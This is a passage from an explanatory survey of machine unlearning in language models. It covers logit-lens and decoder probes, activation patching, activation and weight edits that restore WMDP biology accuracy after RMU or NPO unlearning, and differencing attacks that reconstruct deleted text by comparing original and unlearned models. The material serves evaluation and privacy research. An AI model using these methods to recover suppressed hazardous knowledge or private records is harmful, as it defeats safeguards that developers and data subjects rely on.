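Facts aren't stored in the weights in readable form, so a tester needs a way to turn hidden states into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state, as if that layer were the last.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words. The rows of the output matrix are (2, 0) for "Spain", (1, 1) for "France" and (0, 2) for "unknown". Each word's logit is the dot product of its row with the hidden state.

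| Layer | Hidden state | Logits | "Spain" | "France" | "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (2, 0.5) | 4, 2.5, 1 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Last | (−1, 2) | −2, 1, 4 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95.0% |

This model almost always answers "unknown", but an attacker with the weights can see that its earlier layers gave "Spain" a high probability, which the later layers reduced.

This pattern is likely if unlearning mainly changes the later layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared the hidden states that the same text produced before and after unlearning, in five languages. The states stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and then diverged sharply. The paper concludes that unlearning leaves the knowledge largely intact and changes how the model turns it into output. This is plausible, but the similarity is weak evidence for it, because a single fact may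 account for so little of a hidden state that the states would stay similar even if the fact were gone.

### What Patil and colleagues found in edited models

Patil and colleagues tested the logit lens on GPT-J, an open-weight model, after trying to delete one fact at a time. Their main editing method, ROME, changes the weights of a single layer. They chose 587 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-J could state correctly, and edited the model to give a meaningless reply in place of each one. The edits worked by the usual measures, and accuracy on randomly chosen other facts fell by less than one point.

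They then collected candidate answers from the middle layers in two ways. One took the most probable words at several layers. The other took the words whose probability rose or fell most from one layer to the next, since a deleted answer often appears and then vanishes. The better method gave the 38% recovery mentioned earlier, with a budget of 20 candidates. It still recovered 18% with a single guess, and a budget above 20 helped little. Recovery was highest on a second dataset, zsRE, with MEMIT, an editing method that changes several layers. The logit lens recovered 89% of the answers in that case.

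Patil and colleagues then changed the goal of the edit to defend against these readings. The table gives results for ROME on CounterFact with 20 candidates. For the activations, it uses the better of the two readings.

| What the edit trains the model to do | Recovered from activations | Recovered by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Give a meaningless reply | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Give a specific false answer | 99.8% | 20.1% |
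| Keep the answer out of the top words at chosen layers | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Spread probability evenly over all words at chosen layers | 2.4% | 27.9% |

The third edit cut recovery to 4.4% for the reading it was built against, but the other reading still recovered 20.3%. The fourth edit worked against both readings, cutting recovery from 38% to 2.4%, but rewording the question still worked almost as well as before. Patil and colleagues could reduce recovery through rewording only by editing so aggressively that accuracy on neighbouring facts changed by 27.8 points.

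The table also shows that a test of activations can't replace a test with prompts. A tester who only read the hidden states would have approved the fourth edit, although any user could get more than a quarter of the deleted facts by rewording the questions. The logit lens examines how the model processes one wording of a question, and an edit may hide the fact only for that wording. An attacker with the weights would try both methods, so a test at this level has to include text attacks.

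These results date from 2023 and cover only single facts with one-token answers, whereas most current methods aim to remove whole topics or people. They also lack a comparison with a model that never learned the facts. A list of twenty likely endings to a sentence about someone's native language will often include the right one, so some of the 38% may be good guesses.

### Training a decoder for each layer

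The logit lens relies on a matrix that was trained to fit the last layer, so it can miss information that a middle layer stores in another form. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a new decoder matrix for every layer instead. Each decoder started as a copy of the unlearned model's output matrix. The researchers trained it on 80% of the forget set's questions to produce the right answers from one layer's hidden states, then tested it on the other 20%. The decoder writes out its answers rather than choosing from four options.

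On TOFU, models treated with almost all the unlearning methods leaked more through the decoders than through their replies. On MUSE's news articles, all the methods reduced verbatim copying in the output to close to zero, but the decoders recovered substantial passages from several layers. When asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model treated with NPO replied 2004, while the decoder at layer 28, three layers before the end, gave the right answer, 2005.

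The decoders changed the ranking of methods on WMDP's biology questions. RMU had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared on the original multiple-choice test, at 31.2% against 42.5% for NPO. It had also resisted linear probes, simple classifiers that try to pick the right option from the hidden states. But when the decoders could write freely, RMU leaked much more than its multiple-choice score suggested. A model can fail a multiple-choice question just by ranking four letters wrongly at one position, so its hidden states may still contain enough information to write out the answer.

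#### The theorem

Reisizadeh and colleagues also offer a theorem on why replies and hidden states can differ. Moving the hidden state after the last layer in some direction v changes the next token's logits. If every logit rises by the same amount, the softmax probabilities stay the same. The paper calls v ε-insensitive if, per unit of movement, every logit's change is within ε of a common shift.

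Now suppose that the hidden state's position along v depends on the answer. Let μ_S be its average position when the answer is S, and let τ² be the variance of random fluctuations around that average. Then

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when the values follow a bell curve. The first line sets a minimum on what the hidden state holds about the answer, and the second sets a maximum on what the next token reveals once the prompt is known.

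If μ_S is normally distributed with variance 3 and τ² is 1, the hidden state holds at least ½ log 4 nats, or one bit, of information. If ε is 0.01, the token reveals at most 0.0003 nats, less than a thousandth of a bit. The minimum depends on the layers that compute the hidden state, and the maximum depends on the output matrix. A developer could therefore reduce the maximum to zero by changing the output matrix, without making the hidden state less informative.

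The theorem shows that such a gap can exist, but not that unlearning creates one, because it assumes the insensitive direction rather than deriving it from any training method. It also covers only the last hidden state, while most of the experiments read earlier layers.

The two bounds also measure different things, because only the second conditions on the prompt. Suppose a model has unlearned nothing and answers every question about TOFU's authors correctly. Each question has only one right answer, so for someone who knows the question, the model's reply can't reduce their uncertainty about the answer. I(S; Z | C) is therefore zero even though the model leaks everything. Conditioning the first bound on the prompt too would remove the gap, because the model computes R from C alone, so the hidden state would add no information either.

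Without that condition, the first quantity can be large even in a model that has forgotten the fact or never learned it. The hidden state shows which author the question names, and if each author has one birthplace, anyone who has the list can look it up from the name. A retrained model would also score above zero.

The proof also requires random fluctuations that are independent of both the prompt and the answer, but the paper defines R as a fixed function of the prompt, which rules them out. The theorem strictly applies only to a model whose hidden states contain added noise. The first bound becomes trivial if the answer comes from a finite list, such as countries, because the entropy power is then zero. The underlying idea is still sound, since an output matrix can ignore part of a hidden state, but the evidence that unlearned models work this way has to come from the experiments.

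#### What the decoders may have learned for themselves

The experiments have a similar gap. TOFU's forget set here contains 400 questions about 20 authors. The decoders train on 320 of the questions and are tested on the other 80. If the split is by question rather than by author, nearly every author in the test also appears in the training questions. A decoder might learn from one answer that an author writes about Kuwait and use this to answer another question about that author. Its matrix has a row for every token in the vocabulary, or about 260 million numbers for the small Llama model used on TOFU, so it has plenty of capacity to memorise.

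Probing a model retrained without the forget set would show how much of the recovery comes from the decoder, but Reisizadeh and colleagues did not do this. Their "Original" model is the model before unlearning, which had learned the forget set. It shows how much a decoder can extract when the knowledge is fully present, but not when it is absent.

The paper also proposes a defence called PARS, which trains the decoders to extract the forget set from chosen layers while training the model to make this harder. The introduction claims perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 sampled replies, but the results table shows smaller effects. The model still gave 13.0% of the answers, compared with 26.7% before unlearning, and leakage over 64 replies fell from 84.3% to 73.7%, a reduction of about 13%.

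PARS also scored −104.6 on a membership-inference test where the original model scored −1.8 and the other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but the MUSE team warned that a score this extreme can reveal the deletion, so it may be a privacy failure.

### Comparing with a model that never learned

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows why it matters to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. The researchers made image classifiers forget one class of images, then trained a linear probe to recognise that class from the hidden states. The probe was right 98.2% of the time on the original model and 45.1% of the time on a retrained model that had never learned the class, presumably because features that help with other images also help to identify this class. After several unlearning methods, the classifiers practically never named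 the class, but the probe still recognised it about 97% to 98% of the time, so the knowledge had clearly survived. Researchers who found 45% without testing a retrained model would have wrongly reported a leak.

Another safeguard is to train the probe without the deleted material. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a model learned an artificial language in which several rules can produce the same symbol, and some of the rules were later deleted. The researchers trained a probe to recognise symbols using only sequences built from the remaining rules, then tested it on sequences that used a deleted rule. The probe could not have learned the deleted rules itself, so success on them has to come from the model's hidden states.

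An equivalent test on TOFU would train a decoder on questions about the retained authors and test it on questions about the deleted ones. If the decoder recovered the deleted facts, that would be more convincing than the existing results, especially if the same decoder failed on a model retrained without the deleted authors. A failure to recover them would be harder to interpret, because the model might still hold the facts in a form that the decoder was not trained to extract.

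### Using the original model as the reader

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use the original model instead of a trained decoder to read the unlearned model's hidden states. To compute their Unlearning Depth Score, they run a question and its answer through the unlearned model and copy the hidden state at one layer, at the position where the model is about to produce the answer. They put this state into the original model at the same place and let the original finish the computation. The answer keeps most of its probability if the copied state still carries the fact, and otherwise the probability falls.

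The original model can partly fill the gap by itself, since its later layers can still draw on the rest of the question. Lee, Kim and Jo therefore do the same with a retrained model first, to see how far the probability falls when the copied state comes from a model that never learned the fact. They drop layers where this fall is 0.05 or less in log-probability. For every other layer l they compute

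erasure(l) = Δ_unlearned(l) / Δ_retrained(l)

where each Δ is the fall in the answer's log-probability, and they limit the ratio to between 0 and 1. The score is the average over layers, weighted by Δ_retrained. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retrained model.

Lee, Kim and Jo illustrate this with a model trained to say "I don't know", where the deleted answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13, the retrained model's hidden state lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's state lowered it by only 0.299, so the erasure score was 0.23 (0.299/1.299). Over all layers the score was 0.209, so most of the fact was still there. The logit lens gave 0.801 on the same scale, which would have led a tester to call the fact mostly erased. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning can rotate or distort the hidden states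 so that a fixed output matrix can no longer decode them, while the remaining layers of the original model still can.

They checked the measure against models whose training history they knew. Versions of the smallest Llama model that had never seen 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000. They also compared 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. Given one model from each group, the score ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. The logit lens did so 93% of the time, and a measure of overall similarity between hidden states only 65%. This last result weakens any argument that knowledge must have survived because the hidden states look similar.

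Results vary by method, so they don't support the blanket claim that unlearning only hides knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo tested the version of each method with the best standard scores on TOFU, and found 0.816 for AltPO, 0.739 for SimNPO, 0.667 for RMU and 0.619 for NPO. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models trained with the forget set from those trained without it, so AltPO passed and the other three fell short. UNDIAL, which trains the model on altered versions of its own logits, scored highest at 0.871 but did very badly on membership inference.

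Gupta and colleagues' 75% recovery from an AltPO model does not necessarily conflict with a score of 0.816, because they attacked a larger model with a smaller forget set and did not attack a retrained model for comparison.

How deeply a method erases knowledge also depends on the type of question. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", yes/no questions scored 0.624, while people's names scored 0.025 and book titles 0.038. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" changes deeper layers for yes/no questions because it works as a denial of the fact, but changes only the output for names because it has no connection to the answer. An average over all questions hides this difference, and a person who asks for deletion is likely to care about names.

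The score is better suited to auditing than to modelling an attack, because it requires the original model and, for a calibrated scale, a retrained one. Without the retrained model, it ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as with it (a rank correlation of 0.994), but individual scores then have no fixed meaning. Limiting the ratio to 1 hides cases where unlearning went too far. Lee, Kim and Jo tested the score only on TOFU's short factual answers, so it is unclear how well it would work for a long laboratory procedure.

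Their result also matters for unlearning successes measured with the logit lens. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) edited different layers of a model and then looked for the deleted answers at intermediate layers. Edits at layer 30 left the knowledge in place, and edits at layer 2 damaged the model's handling of other languages. After edits at layers 9 and 16, recall of the forget set fell to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi. This is much better than usual and suggests that the choice of layer matters. But the logit lens also showed almost no trace of the deleted knowledge in the "historical fiction" model, so these edits still need a test that doesn't depend on the output matrix.

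### Editing activations

All the tests above look for an answer that the model has already computed at some layer. An attacker can also change the hidden states and let the model continue, which may reveal knowledge that was not visible at any layer.

RMU scrambles the hidden states in some of the lower layers, so the layers above receive noise and can't compute the answer. Someone who reads those upper layers won't find it. But if the weights of those layers can still compute the answer, they will do so once an attacker removes the noise.

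Łucki and colleagues tested this on a published version of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU. They found the direction in which unlearning had shifted the hidden states at each layer, and cancelled that shift while the model ran, without changing any weights. They did the same for models they had treated with NPO and with DPO, using DPO as an example of ordinary safety training. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, taking the most probable of the four options as the model's answer. The untreated model scored 64.4%.

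| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| After removing a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| After editing activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Of the three unlearning methods, RMU came closest to passing the logit lens test, which reads a model's hidden states, but it failed completely once the attackers edited the model's activations. The edit hardly changed the model's general knowledge, as its MMLU score was 57.1% before and 57.3% after. RMU was the easiest method to undo, but a tester who relied on reading hidden states would have ranked it as the safest.

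Accuracy recovered by editing a single direction per layer is stronger evidence of surviving knowledge than accuracy from a trained decoder. One direction per layer can't hold the answers to 1,273 questions, so the accuracy has to come from the model's own weights. The weight-removal test supports the same conclusion. Removing 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 54.0%, and deleting weights can't add knowledge of biology.

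NPO resisted better. Editing the model's activations recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost in unlearning, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper removal. But NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, and the edit lowered it further to 45.6%. Some of the accuracy that the attack failed to recover may therefore reflect a loss of general ability.

To reach the 64.7%, Łucki and colleagues also used the original model to find the shift. They report that an attacker can instead compare how the unlearned model handles hazardous and ordinary text, but that access to the original gives better results. A developer who never releases the original model therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. In an earlier experiment, Arditi and Chughtai removed one direction throughout the RMU model and reached 54.2%.

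High accuracy on multiple-choice questions may also overstate how much an attacker who wants working instructions would recover. Łucki and colleagues used the weights to search for strings of text that undo unlearning when placed before a question, and these raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%. When the same model then answered in its own words, it was often wrong and overconfident.

Later studies have tested other ways of editing activations. *Watch the Weights* (2025) found useful directions from the weights alone, without examples of hazardous questions, and recovered 76.92% of the RMU model's original performance in biology and 38.61% in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure is less reliable because RMU lowers that score less, so small changes in it move the percentage a lot. The attack worked worst on models trained to forget the Harry Potter books, which the paper attributes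 to deeper edits.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many separate features, to test whether forgotten features could be restored at middle layers. It concludes that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress information.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) divides what the original model knew into the part that unlearning removed and the part that the unlearned model still has. The remaining part correlated strongly with vulnerability to attack, which suggests that such measurements detect something an attacker can use.

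An attacker with the weights can also feed the model inputs that don't correspond to any words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers before the first layer, and someone running the model herself can supply other numbers. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) proposes learning one such input for a whole collection of edited facts. This is better than learning a separate input for each fact, which could simply encode the answer, because a shared input should capture a general way of undoing the edits. Testing this requires checking whether the shared input also recovers facts that weren't used to train it.

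In the broadest comparison, Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 models that had unlearned hazardous biology through eight methods. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed activations or weights. The original Llama model scored 70% on WMDP's biology questions. The best version of RMU scored 26%, rising to 34% under the strongest prompt attack and 57% under the strongest attack on activations or weights. For six of the other seven methods, the strongest attack on activations or weights raised the score to between 64% and 71%. Most of the gap between the two kinds of attack came from further training of the weights, which is mainly a concern once a developer has released them.

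## Attackers who hold both the original and the unlearned model

In a differencing attack, an attacker learns about a deleted record by comparing results from before and after the deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) explains the attack with a sum like the following. Suppose a company publishes the total salary of its 50 employees, €2,310,000. Alice asks it to delete her record, and it publishes a new total of €2,262,000 for the other 49. Neither total reveals Alice's salary, but anyone who has both can subtract one from the other and learn that she earns €48,000.

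The company deleted Alice's record perfectly, because its second total is the one it would have published if she had never worked there. This is a simple case of exact unlearning. Retraining a language model without the forget set is also exact unlearning, and the retrained model passes any test that uses a retrained model as its reference. But apart from chance variation between training runs, it differs from the original only because of the deleted data, so someone who has both models can learn about that data by comparing them.

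### Detecting that a record was deleted

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* as the first study of this kind of leak in machine unlearning. They tested classifiers, which return a probability for each category an input might belong to. Their attacker has a candidate record, such as a patient's clinical notes, and wants to know whether an operator trained the original model on it and later deleted the record. The attacker sends the record to both models and compares the two lists of probabilities.

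To learn how deleting a record changes a model's outputs, the attacker trains her own "shadow" models on similar data, removes a record from each and retrains. She collects pairs of outputs for the records she deleted and for records that none of the models ever saw, then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

Chen and colleagues score the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen deleted record above a randomly chosen unseen one. On one decision tree, a model that classifies by a series of simple rules, ordinary membership inference against the original had an AUC close to 0.5, about the same as guessing. Comparing the original with the unlearned model raised the AUC to 0.89. Ordinary membership inference needs a model that is noticeably more confident about its training data than about new data, and this tree generalised too well to show such a gap.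 The comparison works without the gap because the other records influence both models in nearly the same way, so their effects mostly cancel out. Chen and colleagues report that the attack also works when an operator deletes several records at once or adds new records at the same time.

They also tried four defences, and three worked: returning the category without its probability, temperature scaling, which changes how sharp the probabilities are, and differential privacy, which adds random noise in training so that no single record can change the model much. Returning only the probability of the top category did not stop the attack.

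Repeated sampling gradually reveals a chatbot's probabilities, even if it returns only text. An attacker with enough saved replies from both the original and the unlearned model could therefore detect a large change in the probability of a short answer, though rarely in that of a long passage.

### Reconstructing the deleted text

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, went further and used both versions of a language model to write out the deleted text. They presented the work at the NeurIPS conference under the title *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. The attack starts by treating unlearning as training in reverse. If someone trained the unlearned model on the deleted texts, its predictions would move towards those texts and it would become more like the original. Wu and colleagues approximate this by assuming that, for each possible next token x,

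p_original(x) ∝ p_unlearned(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ

Here q is the distribution that the deleted texts alone would produce, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the amount of training. The attacker can query both models but doesn't know q. Solving for it gives

log q(x) = log p_unlearned(x) + w · (log p_original(x) − log p_unlearned(x))

where w = 1/λ, and the attacker rescales the results so that they add up to one. If w is 1, the formula returns the original model's own predictions. If w is larger, it exaggerates whatever the original predicted more strongly than the unlearned model does.

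Suppose an attacker wants to complete a deleted medical record that begins "The patient was treated for" and sets w to 2. The formula then amounts to squaring the original model's probability and dividing by the unlearned model's.

| Next word | Original | Unlearned | Original² ÷ unlearned | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "psoriasis" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.800 | 77.7% |
| "eczema" | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.291 | 12.6% |
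| "asthma" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 9.7% |

Both models rank "eczema" above "psoriasis", which suggests that this ranking comes from the remaining data. "Psoriasis" is the only word that lost probability when the developer removed the record, so comparing the models raises its probability to about 78%.

Dividing by the unlearned model's probability causes trouble with very unlikely words. If the original gave some irrelevant word a probability of one in a million and the unlearned model gave it one in ten trillion, its score would be 10, and it would beat "psoriasis". Wu and colleagues therefore consider only words that the original finds reasonably likely:

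p_original(x) ≥ γ · (probability of the original's most likely token)

They set γ to 10⁻⁵. In this example, the filter would exclude any word to which the original gave a probability below 0.000004.

#### What the attack recovered

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B on each of several datasets. For exact unlearning, they repeated the fine-tuning from the pretrained weights without a randomly chosen 10% of the data. The attacker received the first part of each deleted text and used the formula to choose the rest, one token at a time. The table gives the share of deleted texts for which the attack reproduced the whole missing part.

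| Dataset | Model | Unlearned model alone | Original alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE (news) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE (news) | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU (invented authors) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU (invented authors) | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP (biology papers) | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP (biology papers) | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

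An attacker with only the unlearned model recovered almost nothing, as expected after exact unlearning. In every reported case, an attacker with both models recovered more than one with only the original. For Phi-1.5 on MUSE, recovery rose from 10.1% to 22.4%. The WMDP text was ordinary biology from published papers, so these results don't show that the attack can extract hazardous instructions.

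The gain on MUSE was much smaller for Llama2-7B, which had memorised far more of the news articles to begin with. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 for more passes over the data and found that the gain shrank as memorisation grew. They argue that moderate memorisation is the realistic case, because a developer who wants a model to generalise would stop training before it memorised the texts word for word.

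They also simulated a clinic's model. They had another language model write 1,000 patient records, trained the clinic's model on all of them, and then retrained it without 100. The attacker knew only a patient's name, date of birth and visit date. With the original model alone, the attacker recovered 14% of the deleted records in full, and with both models, 21%. This is the most worrying of the experiments, because a colleague or relative could easily know those three facts. However, the training made 11 passes over the records, compared with two or three in the other experiments, so the original had probably memorised more than a carefully trained model would.

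#### Conditions on the result

The figures in the table depend on conditions that many attackers won't meet. The attacker already had the first half of each sentence on MUSE and WMDP and the question on TOFU, and could read probabilities from both models. In every experiment, the deleted data came from a small dataset used for further training, where each text has much more influence than a single page has in a pretraining corpus. The same comparison therefore may not recover a web page that a developer removed from the pretraining data.

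Wu and colleagues found the best values of w on MUSE by comparing the output with the true text, which an attacker can't do for text she doesn't have. The best values were 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama2-7B. Tuning w this way probably inflated the MUSE results only slightly, since the same values also worked on TOFU and WMDP.

The attack gained much less when the developer used approximate unlearning instead of retraining. Wu and colleagues deleted 400 of TOFU's questions from Phi-1.5. The original model alone answered about 28 of them exactly, and comparing it with a retrained model raised this to 48. Comparing it with models treated with three versions of NPO gave between 29 and 32, and three versions of gradient ascent, which trains a model to make larger errors on the forget set, gave between 29 and 36. The smallest gains may be noise, because repeated runs of the main experiments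 varied by up to about one percentage point, or four questions here.

Approximate methods resisted the attack partly because they damaged the model. When unlearning also worsens answers about retained data, the two versions differ in many ways unrelated to the deleted texts, which misleads the attacker. The 36 answers came from the gradient-ascent version that best preserved the model's other knowledge. An approximate method that behaved more like retraining would probably lose this protection.

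Developers could try to hide the difference between the two models. Wu and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the retraining data, up to ten times as much as they had deleted, but recovery fell only slightly. Adding random noise to each training step worked better. With enough noise, an attacker with both models recovered little more than one with only the original. But the retrained model then performed little better on the retained data than the pretrained model had before any of this training.

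### What the original already gives away

An attacker who already holds the original gains little from the unlearned model if the original has memorised a great deal, but gains much more if it generalises well. On MUSE, attacks on the Llama2-7B original alone recovered 88% of what attacks using both models recovered. For Phi-1.5 the share was 45%, and in Chen and colleagues' study the original decision tree alone revealed almost nothing about membership.

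An attacker who compares the original model with the unlearned one can learn which people asked an operator to remove their data, which the original alone can't show. A patient who asks a clinic to delete her record may have a reason she would rather keep private, and exposing the request would draw attention to her.

Still, the objection is right that an attacker with the original can do much of the damage without the unlearned model, and the added risk is not a reason to avoid retraining. If the operator of the Llama2-7B model did nothing, every customer who could start a sentence from the news articles would have a 38.4% chance of extracting the rest. After retraining, a new customer has a 1.3% chance, while someone who kept the original has a 43.8% chance. Retraining protects people from almost everyone but exposes them slightly more to those who saved the old version, so its overall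 benefit depends on how many people did.

### Whether the original is still available

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* argues that attackers will rarely hold both the original and the unlearned model, because operators normally overwrite the original as soon as the unlearned model is ready. It also wrongly objects that Chen and colleagues' attack needs full access to the original's parameters, when in fact their attacker only queries the two models.

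An attacker doesn't have to query both models on the same day. Chen and colleagues point out that she can store the original's answers while it is in service and compare them with the new model's answers later. Wu and colleagues make the same point about a language model's logits, and add that users of open-weight models often save earlier versions to train them further.

Other researchers give reasons why both versions may be available even on a hosted service. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Dual-View Inference Attack* that people who ask for a deletion need to query the model before and after it to check that the operator complied. An auditor might need the same access. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* that commercial platforms such as DataRobot and H2O.ai support several versions of a model. This suggests that operators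 keep old versions, which weakens the premise that the original disappears, but customers may not be able to query them.

Stored answers are much more useful for detecting a deletion than for reconstructing a text. An attacker can detect a deletion using outputs from the original that she saved in advance for each candidate record, but to reconstruct a text she needs the original's probabilities again after every new word. In the medical example, the original would most likely have continued with "eczema" when she queried it, so she would have saved its probabilities for the words after "eczema". The attack picks "psoriasis" instead, so she learns the diagnosis but has no saved probabilities with which to continue to the treatment.

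Wu and colleagues' reply about stored logits is weaker than their results suggest, because their experiments used the original model's predictions at every step. They acknowledge that the attack may fail if the attacker did not save enough outputs. The attacker would also have had to know, before the deletion, which records to ask about. The abstract of *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes the setting more narrowly than the earlier version did, as one where both models' logits are exposed, "such as in open-weight scenarios".

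The overwrite argument is therefore strongest for a closed service whose customers see only text. It is doubtful when the service has returned probabilities, because customers may have kept them.

Overwriting the original also doesn't prevent leaks from the unlearned model itself. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* shows this for image classifiers. Its attacker uses optimisation to construct a typical input for each category, then looks for the category whose input gets an unusual pattern of probabilities. This often identifies the category the operator removed, without access to the original. The refusal-based attack in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* does something similar for language models, using only their replies. Membership tests can also succeed after unlearning. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* introduces a stricter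 auditing method for language models and reports that the method still detected unlearned texts with very high confidence.

### People who did not ask for deletion

Alice chose to have her record deleted, but comparing two versions can also expose people who made no request, as Cohen and colleagues illustrate with the median.

Five employees earn €31,000, €38,000, €44,000, €52,000 and €60,000, and their employer publishes the median, €44,000. The employee on €60,000 asks the employer to delete her record. Four salaries remain, so the employer publishes the lower of the two middle values, €38,000, as the new median. She now knows that a colleague earns exactly €38,000, which she couldn't have learned without deleting her own record.

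#### Experiments on classifiers

Xue and colleagues tested a similar attack on image classifiers. Their attacker asks for the removal of 5% of the training data, then tries to work out which other images are still in the training set. A retrained model usually remains confident about images it was trained on both times, but its confidence about images it never saw tends to shift. For each image, the attacker computes

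Δ = p_unlearned(correct label) − p_original(correct label)

An image that scores 0.99 both before and after unlearning has a Δ of 0 and was probably in the training set. An image that scores 0.70 before and 0.45 after has a Δ of −0.25 and probably wasn't. The attacker uses shadow models to estimate the distribution of Δ for each group, then assigns each image to the group where its Δ is more likely. The table gives the attack's accuracy after exact retraining, where guessing would score 50%.

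| Images and model | Original's confidence only | Unlearned model's confidence only | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

The highest figure is probably inflated. After retraining without 5% of the data, the CIFAR-10 ResNet18's accuracy on new images fell from 81.3% to 67.1%. Removing so little data should not lower accuracy by 14 points, so something else about the retraining may have made the model's confidence on unseen images shift more than usual. The SVHN result is better evidence, because accuracy on new images fell by less than one point and the attack still gained about 12 points from comparing the two models.

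Xue and colleagues also offer a theorem that two versions reveal more about membership than one if and only if the change between versions is distributed differently for members and non-members. Their proof further assumes that the change carries information a single version doesn't provide. This assumption is nearly the conclusion itself, so their case depends on the experiments.

With differential privacy, the attack did about as well as guessing (49% to 54%). But the models' accuracy on new images fell by 33 to 43 points, too large a loss for practical use at that setting.

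Fu and colleagues built an attack that sorts records into deleted, retained and never seen. It trains one classifier on the differences or the sums of the two models' probabilities. In one test, it scored 95.6% overall against a model whose operator had split the training data among several sub-models and retrained only those whose data included deleted records. It identified retained records about as well as deleted ones. Running ordinary membership inference on each model separately and combining the results worked poorly, because this ignores how the two models are related and can label a record as missing from the original model's training data but present in the unlearned model's.

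The evidence that retained data becomes easier to identify even from the unlearned model alone is less clear. An existing attack correctly labelled 80.3% of retained CIFAR-10 images as training data before unlearning and 90.9% afterwards. These percentages cover only training images. If the attack also labelled more unseen images as training data after unlearning, it may simply have become more likely to give any image that label. The comparison between the original and unlearned models is stronger evidence because the three-way score penalises such mistakes.

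Fu and colleagues tested one language model, used for classification, and Xue and colleagues tested only image models. Their results show that the problem exists for neural networks, but not how much comparing the original and unlearned versions of a chatbot would reveal about people whose data remains in both.

#### Using deletion requests to extract a dataset

The median is easy to attack because publishing it exposes somebody's salary even without deletions. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a statistic that is safe to publish once but becomes unsafe when people can delete their data.

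Suppose a dataset contains numbers from 1 to 100. Other people hold about half of them, one copy each, and an attacker has contributed 300 copies of every number. The curator publishes roughly how many of the 100 numbers have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One person can change this figure by at most one, so the curator could publish it once with a little random noise and reveal almost nothing about anyone.

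The attacker wants to know how many of the numbers from 1 to 10 belong to other people, so she deletes two of her copies of each. A number that only she holds now has 298 copies, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by three, while a number that someone else also holds has 299, which leaves a remainder of 2. The numbers from 11 to 100 still have 300 or 301 copies each, so their remainders are 0 or 1. The published figure counts only numbers with a remainder of 2, so it now gives her an approximate answer. She then deletes one more copy of each number from 1 to 10, which brings her own copies back to a multiple of three, and moves on to another group. If the noise isn't too large, enough of these answers let her work out nearly the whole dataset.

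The attacker needs an enormous number of records for this attack, but Cohen and colleagues construct another task in which she needs very few, and that number can grow as slowly as one likes as the dataset grows. In that task, too, a curator could safely publish one result, but retraining after each deletion lets the attacker reconstruct almost everyone else's data.

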